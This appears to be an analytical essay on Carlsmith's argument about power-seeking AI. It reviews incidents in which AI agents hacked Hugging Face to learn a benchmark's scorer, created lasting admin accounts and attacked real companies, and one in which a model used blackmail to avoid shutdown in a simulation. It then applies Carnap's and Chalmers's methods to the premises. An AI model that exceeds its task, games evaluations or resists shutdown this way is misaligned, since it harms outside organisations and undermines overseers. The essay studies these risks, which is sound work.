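| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 runs | Yes | Probably, in at least some runs | Yes, including influence over people | No |
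| AISI: five other models, 44 runs | No such behaviour found | – | – | – |
| Simulated situations, 16 models | Yes, as far as the models' developers were concerned | Probably, unless the models treated the scene as fiction | Yes, most clearly in avoiding shutdown | No |

The first column is the easiest to fill in. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack only the assigned target, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. AISI clearly didn't intend its agents to deceive people, though it never told them not to, because that hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In the simulated situations, the experimenters deliberately created the temptation, but that doesn't mean they intended the models to give in to it, just as a shop that leaves a wallet on the counter to test its staff doesn't intend anyone to steal it. Carlsmith's definition also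 refers to the intentions of a system's designers, not those of the people testing it.

### Faulty objectives or a faulty set-up?

The companies describe their incidents differently. OpenAI calls its agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

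Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a system to have a goal of its own in that sense. A system that gives too much weight to finishing the job its user gave it, and too little to everyone else's interests, has a problem with its objectives. A faulty set-up doesn't rule out faulty objectives, because it explains how the system was able to act as it did but not why it did so.

Behaviour that would have disappeared if the system had known all the facts is not necessarily an honest mistake. The Hugging Face attack was not one. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the passing answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer, the program that would mark their work, would check how they had got the answer, so they didn't simply submit it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Had the agents known this, they would have had little reason to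 attack anyone.

It makes more sense to ask whether the system's designers would have approved of what it did, given what it believed at the time. The agents believed that Hugging Face was a real company and that attacking it was outside their task. One agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its own task was impossible and its peers were doing it. OpenAI would not have approved of that reasoning even if everything the agent believed about the scorer had been true. So the problem was largely with what the agents were trying to do.

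Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's evaluations is harder to classify by the same test. It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Given that belief, the exercise required it to attack. But a system strongly driven to finish a task may be too quick to accept a belief that allows it to, and its objectives would then have helped cause the mistake. Anthropic accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed.

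Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse, because it recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real and didn't stop in any of them. Anthropic says in one passage that in two of these runs the model decided the real company must be part of the exercise. In another passage, it gives this explanation for every run in which a model carried on. If the second passage is right, more of the behaviour came from bad judgement and less from bad objectives.

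In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its task. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still misbehaved, so the error can't fully explain the misbehaviour. AISI remains unsure to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional test.

Carlsmith's question is about what a system pursues. Training shapes that, so evidence about training would help answer it. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for the result. Unauthorised probing of this general kind became more common during part of one training run that contributed to the main model in the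 attack.

OpenAI also believes that the agents' unofficial message board grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. If so, this is a case of goal misgeneralisation that contributed to a real break-in, whereas the examples available to Hadshar in 2023 were few, disputed and harmless. But this is the company's own after-the-fact explanation, and the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers involved.

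### Breaking in for a test score

The agents ultimately wanted something quite narrow from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, but they concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but on both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing mark.

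Knowing how one benchmark marks its tests is useful for almost nothing else, so it isn't power in Carlsmith's sense, which requires something that helps many agents with many objectives. Passwords, administrator access and a route to the internet are useful for many purposes. The AI model labelled 66 of the 100 agents as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. A few weeks earlier, agents in another run of the benchmark had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services, and one had created a lasting account there, which looks like an effort to keep power as well as gain it.

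The attack counts as power-seeking under Carlsmith's definition, because the definition applies whatever the power is for and his examples include hacking that designers don't intend. It also fits the usual explanation of instrumental convergence quite well, since the agents sought something generally useful to serve a goal unrelated to power.

The definition also does not require malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That may be true, but the agent still gained access to the machines.

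But a definition broad enough to include this attack also includes much less serious behaviour. Suppose an office assistant program can't open a spreadsheet with its own password. Its owner has forbidden it to use anyone else's, but it finds a manager's password in a shared folder and uses it because it gives too much weight to finishing the job. By Carlsmith's definition, this is misaligned power-seeking, even if the program only corrects a spelling mistake in the spreadsheet.

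On the broad definition, misaligned power-seeking had no public examples in 2023 and now has several. That is a real change in the evidence, but it is less alarming than the term suggests. Someone who takes power-seeking to mean an attempt to rule the world will conclude far too much from hearing that researchers have observed it.

We could use a narrower definition, on which a system seeks power only if it tries to get more than its task requires or keeps power that is no longer useful. On that definition, the evidence from Hugging Face is mixed. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. They found none, and the coordinating agent seems to have lost interest, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. Some agents also agreed to experiments that could ruin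 or end their own runs, to get information for the others. We would not expect this from systems that want to stay in operation, although several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

On the other hand, one agent reasoned that acquiring general capabilities could help its peers, which comes close to wanting power for no particular purpose. Agents also obtained administrator access to OpenAI's internal service again on 13 July, after most of the Hugging Face attackers had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure what the agents used this access for, if anything.

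The other cases include more familiar kinds of power. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. It failed, then found a way to do without one. AISI's agent sought influence over a person. Opus 4 used blackmail to try to stay switched on, and writers on instrumental convergence have used staying switched on as their example for years. The blackmail fits the idea of keeping power better than anything the agents did at Hugging Face, but it happened in a scenario researchers had written.

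### Nowhere near a trillion dollars

Every answer in the last column of the table is no, and none is close to yes. The Hugging Face agents ran code on 41 of the company's machines. If the whole incident cost $100 million (an invented figure), it would take 10,000 such attacks to reach $1 trillion. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions, and the simulated blackmail had no real victim.

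Hadshar wrote in 2023 that no example of specification gaming had been catastrophic, and none of these cases was either. Anyone who expects misaligned power-seeking to do damage on the scale premise 4 describes still has to extrapolate from much smaller incidents or argue from general principles.

The records provide more evidence about how people respond to early warnings, which was one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting premise 4. OpenAI responded slowly at first. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weakness it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within four days agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own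 network on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. It then shut down the whole family of models and locked away the files needed to run them.

AISI acted faster. It stopped its tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the break-in until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. A forecaster could reasonably see this as evidence that people respond to warning shots, or that they tend to need several. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

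### Runs in which nothing happened

AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs. The 19 actions it found came from two models, in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. It found none in the 44 runs of the other five models. Those five models also had a difficult objective and an open internet connection, so these circumstances allowed power-seeking but did not guarantee it.

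This is only weak evidence that the five models are safe. If the 44 runs were split equally, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved in about 21% of its runs, as Mythos 5 did, would still have about a 12% chance of misbehaving in none of nine runs. The runs also weren't fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

The six bad runs in Anthropic's much larger review were about one in every 23,500 runs. But the reviewers were looking for break-ins to real systems, so that figure wouldn't include runs where a model overstepped in a smaller way.

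Most of these runs showed no misaligned power-seeking, but one instance is enough to show that a model isn't fully PS-aligned. Subject to the doubts about objectives, several of these models have failed that standard. Premise 3 is about the inputs that systems would receive *if deployed*, but these records come from tests and simulations, most of them with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. The premises are also about APS systems. These agents clearly made plans and understood what access would let them do, but whether they are better hackers than the best humans is a separate question.

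Ordinary use may give systems far fewer occasions to misbehave. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. Few customers ask a chatbot to spend several days on an impossible hacking task. OpenAI also found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the benchmark.

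Even if the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a product that handled a million similar runs would still produce about 100 attempts, and the model would be practically PS-misaligned. OpenAI adds that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. As with the warehouse alarm, catching attempts is relevant to premise 4, and preventing them to premise 3.

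## Separating the definitions from the factual claims

Philosophers have met similar problems in other subjects. The laws of physics partly define the terms they use, arguments about free will often depend on what "free" means, and critics of Darwin complain that "survival of the fittest" is true by definition. The methods for handling these cases also work fairly well on Carlsmith's premises.

### Carnap's two sentences

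In the 1950s, Rudolf Carnap wanted to know which parts of a physical theory state facts and which only give words their meaning. Carl Hempel had pointed out that the same sentences seem to do both. For example, we can't define "electromagnetic field" by pointing to one, so we learn the term from the laws of physics and from rules that connect fields to things we can see or feel. But those laws and rules can't be mere definitions, because physicists also use them to make predictions.

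Carnap announced a solution in a lecture in December 1959. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, prints the transcript with an introduction. The solution relies on an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had thirty years earlier, which is to replace each theoretical term in a theory with "something". (Carnap believed for a while that he had invented this himself, until he found the passage in his own copy of Ramsey's book, neatly underlined.)

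Write the theory as TC(*t*, *o*), where *t* stands for its theoretical terms and *o* for its observational ones. Carnap splits it into two sentences, which philosophers now name after Ramsey and himself:

- Ramsey sentence: ∃*u* TC(*u*, *o*), or "there is something that fits the theory's description".
- Carnap sentence: ∃*u* TC(*u*, *o*) → TC(*t*, *o*), or "if there is something that fits the description, then the theory's terms refer to such a thing".

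Suppose a village doctor says that grottle is a germ that lives in the well and causes the rash going round. The Ramsey sentence is "Some germ lives in the well and causes the rash". It could be false, because the rash might come from a dye. The Carnap sentence is "If some germ lives in the well and causes the rash, then grottle is such a germ". No test of the water could refute the Carnap sentence, because it only specifies how the doctor uses the word "grottle".

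Carnap lists three results. The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are together logically equivalent to the original theory, so splitting the theory doesn't change its content. The Ramsey sentence has all the observational consequences of the whole theory. The Carnap sentence has no factual content, because replacing its theoretical terms with "something" produces a logical truth.

Quine called the method ingenious, but he and Hempel still saw no point in the distinction, since scientists can revise either kind of sentence when the evidence goes against it. Psillos objects that Carnap called sentences analytic only within a particular language and never claimed they were beyond revision. On Carnap's view, scientists who adopt a radically different theory have to draw the line again. Similarly, if Carlsmith redefined "practically PS-aligned", different steps would become true by definition,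 and he would need to estimate the probabilities of the premises again.

"PS-aligned" is an abbreviation, so we can replace it with its definition. Carnap's method is more useful for "objective", which we understand largely through what objectives are supposed to do. For example, one very small theory is that training gives some AI systems faulty objectives, which cause them to try to take over computers or money that their designers didn't want them to have. Its Ramsey sentence is that training gives some AI systems *some feature or other* that causes them to do this. Its Carnap sentence is that, if training produces such a feature, faulty objectives are a feature of that kind.

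Someone who doubts that AI systems really have objectives can therefore reject the word "objective" and still accept the Ramsey sentence, which is the part that ought to worry people. Using the word doesn't show that the feature exists. Researchers might show that by finding the feature inside a system and checking that the attempts stop when engineers remove it.

Ramsey sentences can be too easy to make true, though. Uebel (2010) describes the now standard criticism of Ramsey's method, which comes from the mathematician Max Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell. Roughly, if "something" can be any collection of things, however arbitrary, then something will nearly always fit the description if the world contains enough things. In the AI case, someone could say the "feature" is whatever state a system is in just before it hacks into a computer, and then every system that hacks would have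 it. To avoid this, we have to take "causes" seriously and require a feature that lets researchers predict what the system will do in situations they haven't tried.

Carnap didn't expect physicists to speak in Ramsey sentences, because even to report yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara they would have to state the whole theory in which the word "temperature" appears. AI researchers can likewise keep using the word "objective", as long as they can restate their claims without it when someone challenges them.

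### Banning the word

A simpler method, which requires no logic, is to separate the meanings of the disputed phrase and see whether any disagreement remains. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers discusses William James's story of people arguing over whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps the trunk between them. He does if "go round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once the people arguing have separated these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

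It is often hard to say what a word means, so Chalmers suggests that people in a dispute stop using the word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. The sentence must also be part of their original disagreement, which is roughly the case if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original dispute. If they find such a sentence, their dispute is at least partly about facts, and if they can't, it was probably only about the word.

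If two neighbours disagree about whether a third is a thief and stop using the word "thief", they will quickly find that they still disagree about whether he took the bicycle. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop saying "planet". Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that people can't state a real disagreement without them. "Good" might be one. This matters for premise 6, because people may agree on everything that would happen under AI rule and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

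When the dispute is about what something *is*, Chalmers recommends replacing the word with numbered versions. Suppose Priya says that most advanced AI systems will be misaligned, and Tom says that most won't. They could define:

- misaligned₁: having objectives that differ in some way from those the designers wanted;
- misaligned₂: being such that, in ordinary use, the system would try to take control that its designers didn't want it to have.

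Priya and Tom will probably agree that nearly all systems will be misaligned₁. If both also think that about 20% will be misaligned₂, they were arguing about what "misaligned" means. If Priya thinks 60% will be misaligned₂ and Tom thinks 5%, they disagree about the systems themselves, and they now know to look at how systems behave in ordinary use.

Chalmers points out that people can also agree only verbally. Two forecasters might both give premise 3 a probability of 40%, while one is thinking of any faulty objective and the other of attempts to take control. Verbal agreement is harder to notice than a verbal dispute, because people seldom examine what they agree on.

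The method also helps with real incidents. Anthropic considers its models' break-ins at three organisations closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and a critic might disagree. If both sides avoid those two terms, they can ask whether Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real (it did) and whether it would have stopped if its instructions had made clear that the company hadn't agreed to take part. Engineers could investigate the second question by repeating the test many times with those instructions in a properly sealed environment. If the model always stopped, the critic would have much less to object to, whatever Anthropic called the failure.

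Sometimes the name still matters. One of Chalmers's examples is "torture", because people react very differently to an act once they agree to call it that. If a law required companies to report alignment failures but not operational ones, Anthropic and its critic would have good reason to keep arguing about which term applies.

### Survival of the fittest

If "the fittest" means the organisms that leave the most offspring, then it is true by definition that the fittest leave the most offspring. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey call this the "tautology problem". If biologists define fitness by how many offspring organisms actually leave, they can't then use fitness to explain why some organisms leave more than others.

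Mills and Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, answered that fitness is a propensity, or disposition, to have offspring rather than the number an organism actually has. Robert Brandon had made a similar proposal a year earlier. Suppose two identical moths live in the same garden. A car hits one before it can breed, and the other leaves two hundred offspring. On the propensity view, they were equally fit and differed only in luck. A fitter moth can also leave fewer offspring than a less fit one, so it isn't true by definition that the fitter of two moths will leave more.

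These biologists and philosophers weren't writing about AI, so this is only an analogy, but we can also call an AI system misaligned either for what it has done or for what it is disposed to do. Carlsmith's full PS-alignment is about dispositions, since it covers inputs that the system will never receive. Practical PS-alignment is closer to a record of events. Once a system is in use, it is practically PS-misaligned if and only if it seeks power in the relevant way at some point. So saying that a warehouse system locked its managers out because it was practically PS-misaligned explains no more than saying it did so because it is the sort of system that at some point does such things.

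A measured propensity is more informative. The earlier system that seeks power on one input in a million will probably be practically PS-aligned if it receives a thousand inputs and almost certainly won't be if it receives ten million, but its propensity is the same in both cases.

These predictions follow from the rate by arithmetic, so we learn nothing new about AI from that step. The factual questions are whether the testers have the rate right and whether it stays the same outside the laboratory. The rate may change if people there behave differently from testers, or if the system can tell the two groups apart.

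Carnap had a related difficulty defining "soluble", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories*. Suppose a thing is soluble in water if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. A piece of wood that nobody ever puts in water then counts as soluble, because it never fails to dissolve.

The definition of "practically PS-aligned" has the same odd consequence. If a company never uses a system, the system receives no inputs, so it never seeks power on any input it receives. It therefore counts as practically PS-aligned, even if it would seek power as soon as someone switched it on. Premise 3 avoids this problem because it covers the inputs that systems would receive *if deployed*. But a researcher who left out those words and counted every unused system as a success would get a misleadingly reassuring result.

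Carnap fixed the definition by applying it only to things that have been tested. A thing put in water is soluble if it dissolves and not soluble if it doesn't, and the rule leaves open whether a thing that is never put in water is soluble. We could treat AI systems the same way. A system that has had many chances to take control and ignored them all has earned some trust in similar situations. A system that has never had the chance hasn't earned that trust, even though neither system has ever tried to take control.

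*Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving, and at best points to an explanation. Chemistry explains why sugar dissolves. Similarly, a system's tendency to seek power on one input in a million is worth knowing about, but researchers would have to study the system's training to explain that tendency.

Beatty and Mills (by then named Finsen) later criticised their own proposal too. Sober (2001) reports that they asked whether biologists should define fitness over a single generation. A plant that produces a huge number of feeble seedlings does well over one generation but badly over three. Results for AI systems can also depend on how long testers watch. A system waiting for a good opportunity may behave perfectly for a month, so testers who stop then would put its rate at zero.

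### Premises 3 and 4 in other words

The full wording of the premises already avoids "aligned" and "misaligned", but it still includes "seek power", which people can read in very different ways. Carlsmith's examples are more concrete. They include an AI breaking out of a contained environment, getting money or extra computing power, making back-up copies of itself, impersonating people, lying to people about its goals, and resisting attempts to retrain it or shut it off.

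Let "taking control" mean gaining or keeping power, by steps like these, in ways that a system's designers didn't intend. It covers small cases as well as large ones. Supposing in each case that the earlier premises are true, the two premises become:

- **Premise 3:** It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never, in ordinary use, try to take control because of faults in what they are pursuing than to build ones that sometimes would but still look worth deploying.
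- **Premise 4:** By 2070, people will have deployed some APS systems that try to take control because of such faults, and these attempts will have caused something like $1 trillion of damage between them.

The table separately lists the factual claims that someone asserting both premises would normally defend, with suggested evidence for or against each. The first four belong to premise 3 and the last two to premise 4.

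| Factual claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Aims.** Training will often leave APS systems pursuing things their designers didn't want. | Systems keep pursuing the wrong thing in new settings, even after careful training. | Developers can choose what a system pursues and confirm it in settings that the training didn't cover. |
| **Control.** In ordinary use, these aims would sometimes lead systems to try to take control. | Systems doing routine jobs take passwords, money or computing power without permission. | Systems with bad aims and plenty of real chances to take control leave them alone. |
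| **Difficulty.** It is much harder to eliminate these attempts than to build a system that still makes some. | Training stops the attempts that testers look for but not others, or makes the system far less useful. | Cheap training also stops attempts of kinds that nobody trained against. |
| **Appearance.** Systems that would make such attempts can still look worth deploying. | Researchers plant faults in systems on purpose, and independent testers miss them. | Testers find nearly all the planted faults, and customers avoid systems that have any. |
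| **Release.** Someone will deploy at least one such system by 2070. | Companies release systems despite known faults because their rivals are about to. | Companies or regulators regularly hold back doubtful systems, and nobody else releases them. |
| **Damage.** By 2070, the attempts will have caused something like $1 trillion of damage. | Losses grow from one incident to the next, and systems regain access after people remove it. | Losses stay small even as more capable systems come into wide use. |

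The table doesn't need a row for whether the deployed systems will try to take control at all, because that step is true by definition. If a reader would give it a probability of 80%, the other 20% is doubt about a different claim and belongs in that claim's row.

The rows aren't independent, so a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each one assuming that the rows above it are true, as Carlsmith does with his premises. The premises can be true even if some of the rows are false. Premise 3, for example, is a comparison, and it could be true even if training produced bad aims only occasionally, provided those few cases were very hard to rule out. The table is most useful for deciding where a doubt belongs. Someone who thinks that AI systems will be too cautious to take control should count that doubt only in the control row.

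We can sort evidence in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face supports the claim about aims, since the agents put getting a passing mark ahead of staying within their task. It supports the claim about control more weakly, because the test was not much like ordinary use. It barely supports the claim about damage. An incident can count as evidence for several claims, as long as the forecaster can say what it adds to each.

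### Moving a claim from one premise to another

Carnap could divide a theory differently because the new parts were together equivalent to the old ones. Similarly, if a new definition moves a factual claim from premise 4 to premise 3, the doubt about that claim has to move with it, and the overall probability should stay the same.

Suppose someone defines "misaligned" so strongly that premise 3 comes to include everything in premise 4. This is an idealisation. Premise 3 is about how hard systems are to build, and no sensible definition of a system's faults would also guarantee that someone deploys it. But the extreme case is easy to calculate. On Carlsmith's figures, the probability of the strengthened premise is the probability that both of the old ones are true, given premises 1 and 2:

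P(3 and 4 | 1, 2) = P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) = 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26

Premise 4 now follows, so its probability rises to 100%. The table compares this with other ways of treating the two premises. Each total also includes Carlsmith's figures for the other four premises.

| What the reader does | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Carlsmith's wording and figures | 40% | 65% | 5.1% |
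| Moves all of premise 4 into premise 3 and lowers premise 3 to match | 26% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Moves only the severity of the damage into premise 3 and lowers it to match | 28.8% | 90% | 5.1% |
| Moves all of premise 4 into premise 3 but leaves premise 3 at 40% | 40% | 100% | 7.9% |
| Halves premise 3 because of one doubt | 20% | 65% | 2.6% |
| Halves both premises because of the same doubt | 20% | 32.5% | 1.3% |

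The row about severity is more realistic than the extreme case. It uses the earlier hypothetical split of Carlsmith's 65% into a 90% chance that someone deploys such systems and a 72% chance that the systems then do enough damage. Moving the 72% into premise 3 lowers that premise from 40% to 28.8% (0.40 × 0.72) and leaves premise 4 at 90%.

A reader who arrives at 7.9% has raised her estimate of the risk by more than half without learning anything about AI. She accepted a stronger definition and correctly treated premise 4 as certain, but forgot that the same definition makes premise 3 less likely.

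The reader who arrives at 1.3% has made the opposite mistake. Suppose he doubts that AI systems will try to take control, so he cuts premise 3 from 40% to 20%. He then sees the words "seek power" in premise 4 and halves that figure too, for the same reason. But premise 4 is conditional on premise 3, so its probability already assumes that his doubt was wrong. He should leave premise 4 at 65%, which gives 2.6% overall.

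He can avoid the mistake by asking whether he would still have the doubt if he learned that premise 3 was true. If he wouldn't, the doubt should lower only his probability for premise 3. If he also suspects that most attempts will be feeble, part of his doubt would remain, and he could reasonably lower his probability for premise 4 a little, perhaps to 55%, which would make the total about 2.2%. He could also halve his probability for premise 4 for a separate reason, such as confidence in regulators, and 1.3% would then be a reasonable answer.

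These mistakes can make two people seem to disagree much more than they do. If one accepts Carlsmith's figures and the other has a single doubt that halves the probability of premise 3, their totals should be 5.1% and 2.6%, which differ by a factor of two. If each makes the mistake that favors their own side, their totals are 7.9% and 1.3%, which differ by a factor of about six.

### Is the restatement too narrow?

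One possible objection is that stating the premises more precisely leaves out more of the ways disaster could happen. Carlsmith raises this problem about his own argument, which he says focuses on a very specific type of worry. He would add a percentage point or two to his total risk estimate for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

Such cases are easy to imagine. Safe systems might turn out to be only slightly harder to build than dangerous ones, but a reckless company might still skip the extra work. Premise 3 would then be false, since it requires safe systems to be *much* harder to build, but the company's system could still take over. A system might also take over without first doing a trillion dollars of damage.

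This is a good reason not to treat the product of the six premises as the whole risk, but it isn't a reason to keep the premises vague. We can instead write the risk as a sum:

P(catastrophe from AI power-seeking) = P(1 to 6) + P(such a catastrophe without all of 1 to 6)

On Carlsmith's original figures, this is 5.1% plus one or two percentage points, or about 6% to 7%. A forecaster who makes a definition stricter should move the scenarios it excludes from the first term to the second. For example, if she takes the trillion-dollar threshold literally, she might lower premise 4 from 65% to 60%, which reduces the product to 4.7%. If the excluded scenarios were as likely as the rest to end in catastrophe, she should add the missing 0.4 points to the second term, and her overall estimate won't change.

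Vague premises already cover unusual cases, but they also make equivocation easier. Carlsmith accepts that many worthwhile discussions, including his own, rely on imprecise concepts, but he doesn't think the imprecision is harmless.

Someone who can't defend premise 3 could use the extra term to avoid the burden of proof, by saying that the real danger lies in scenarios outside the premise without saying what they are. Those scenarios need evidence too, and usually much of the same evidence. The reckless company scenario doesn't depend on the claim about difficulty, but it still requires a system that tries to take control, a decision to deploy it, and a failure to stop it. So a reader who halves the probability of premise 3 because he doubts that AI systems will try to take control should roughly halve the extra term as well. His overall estimate would then be between about 3% and 3.6%.
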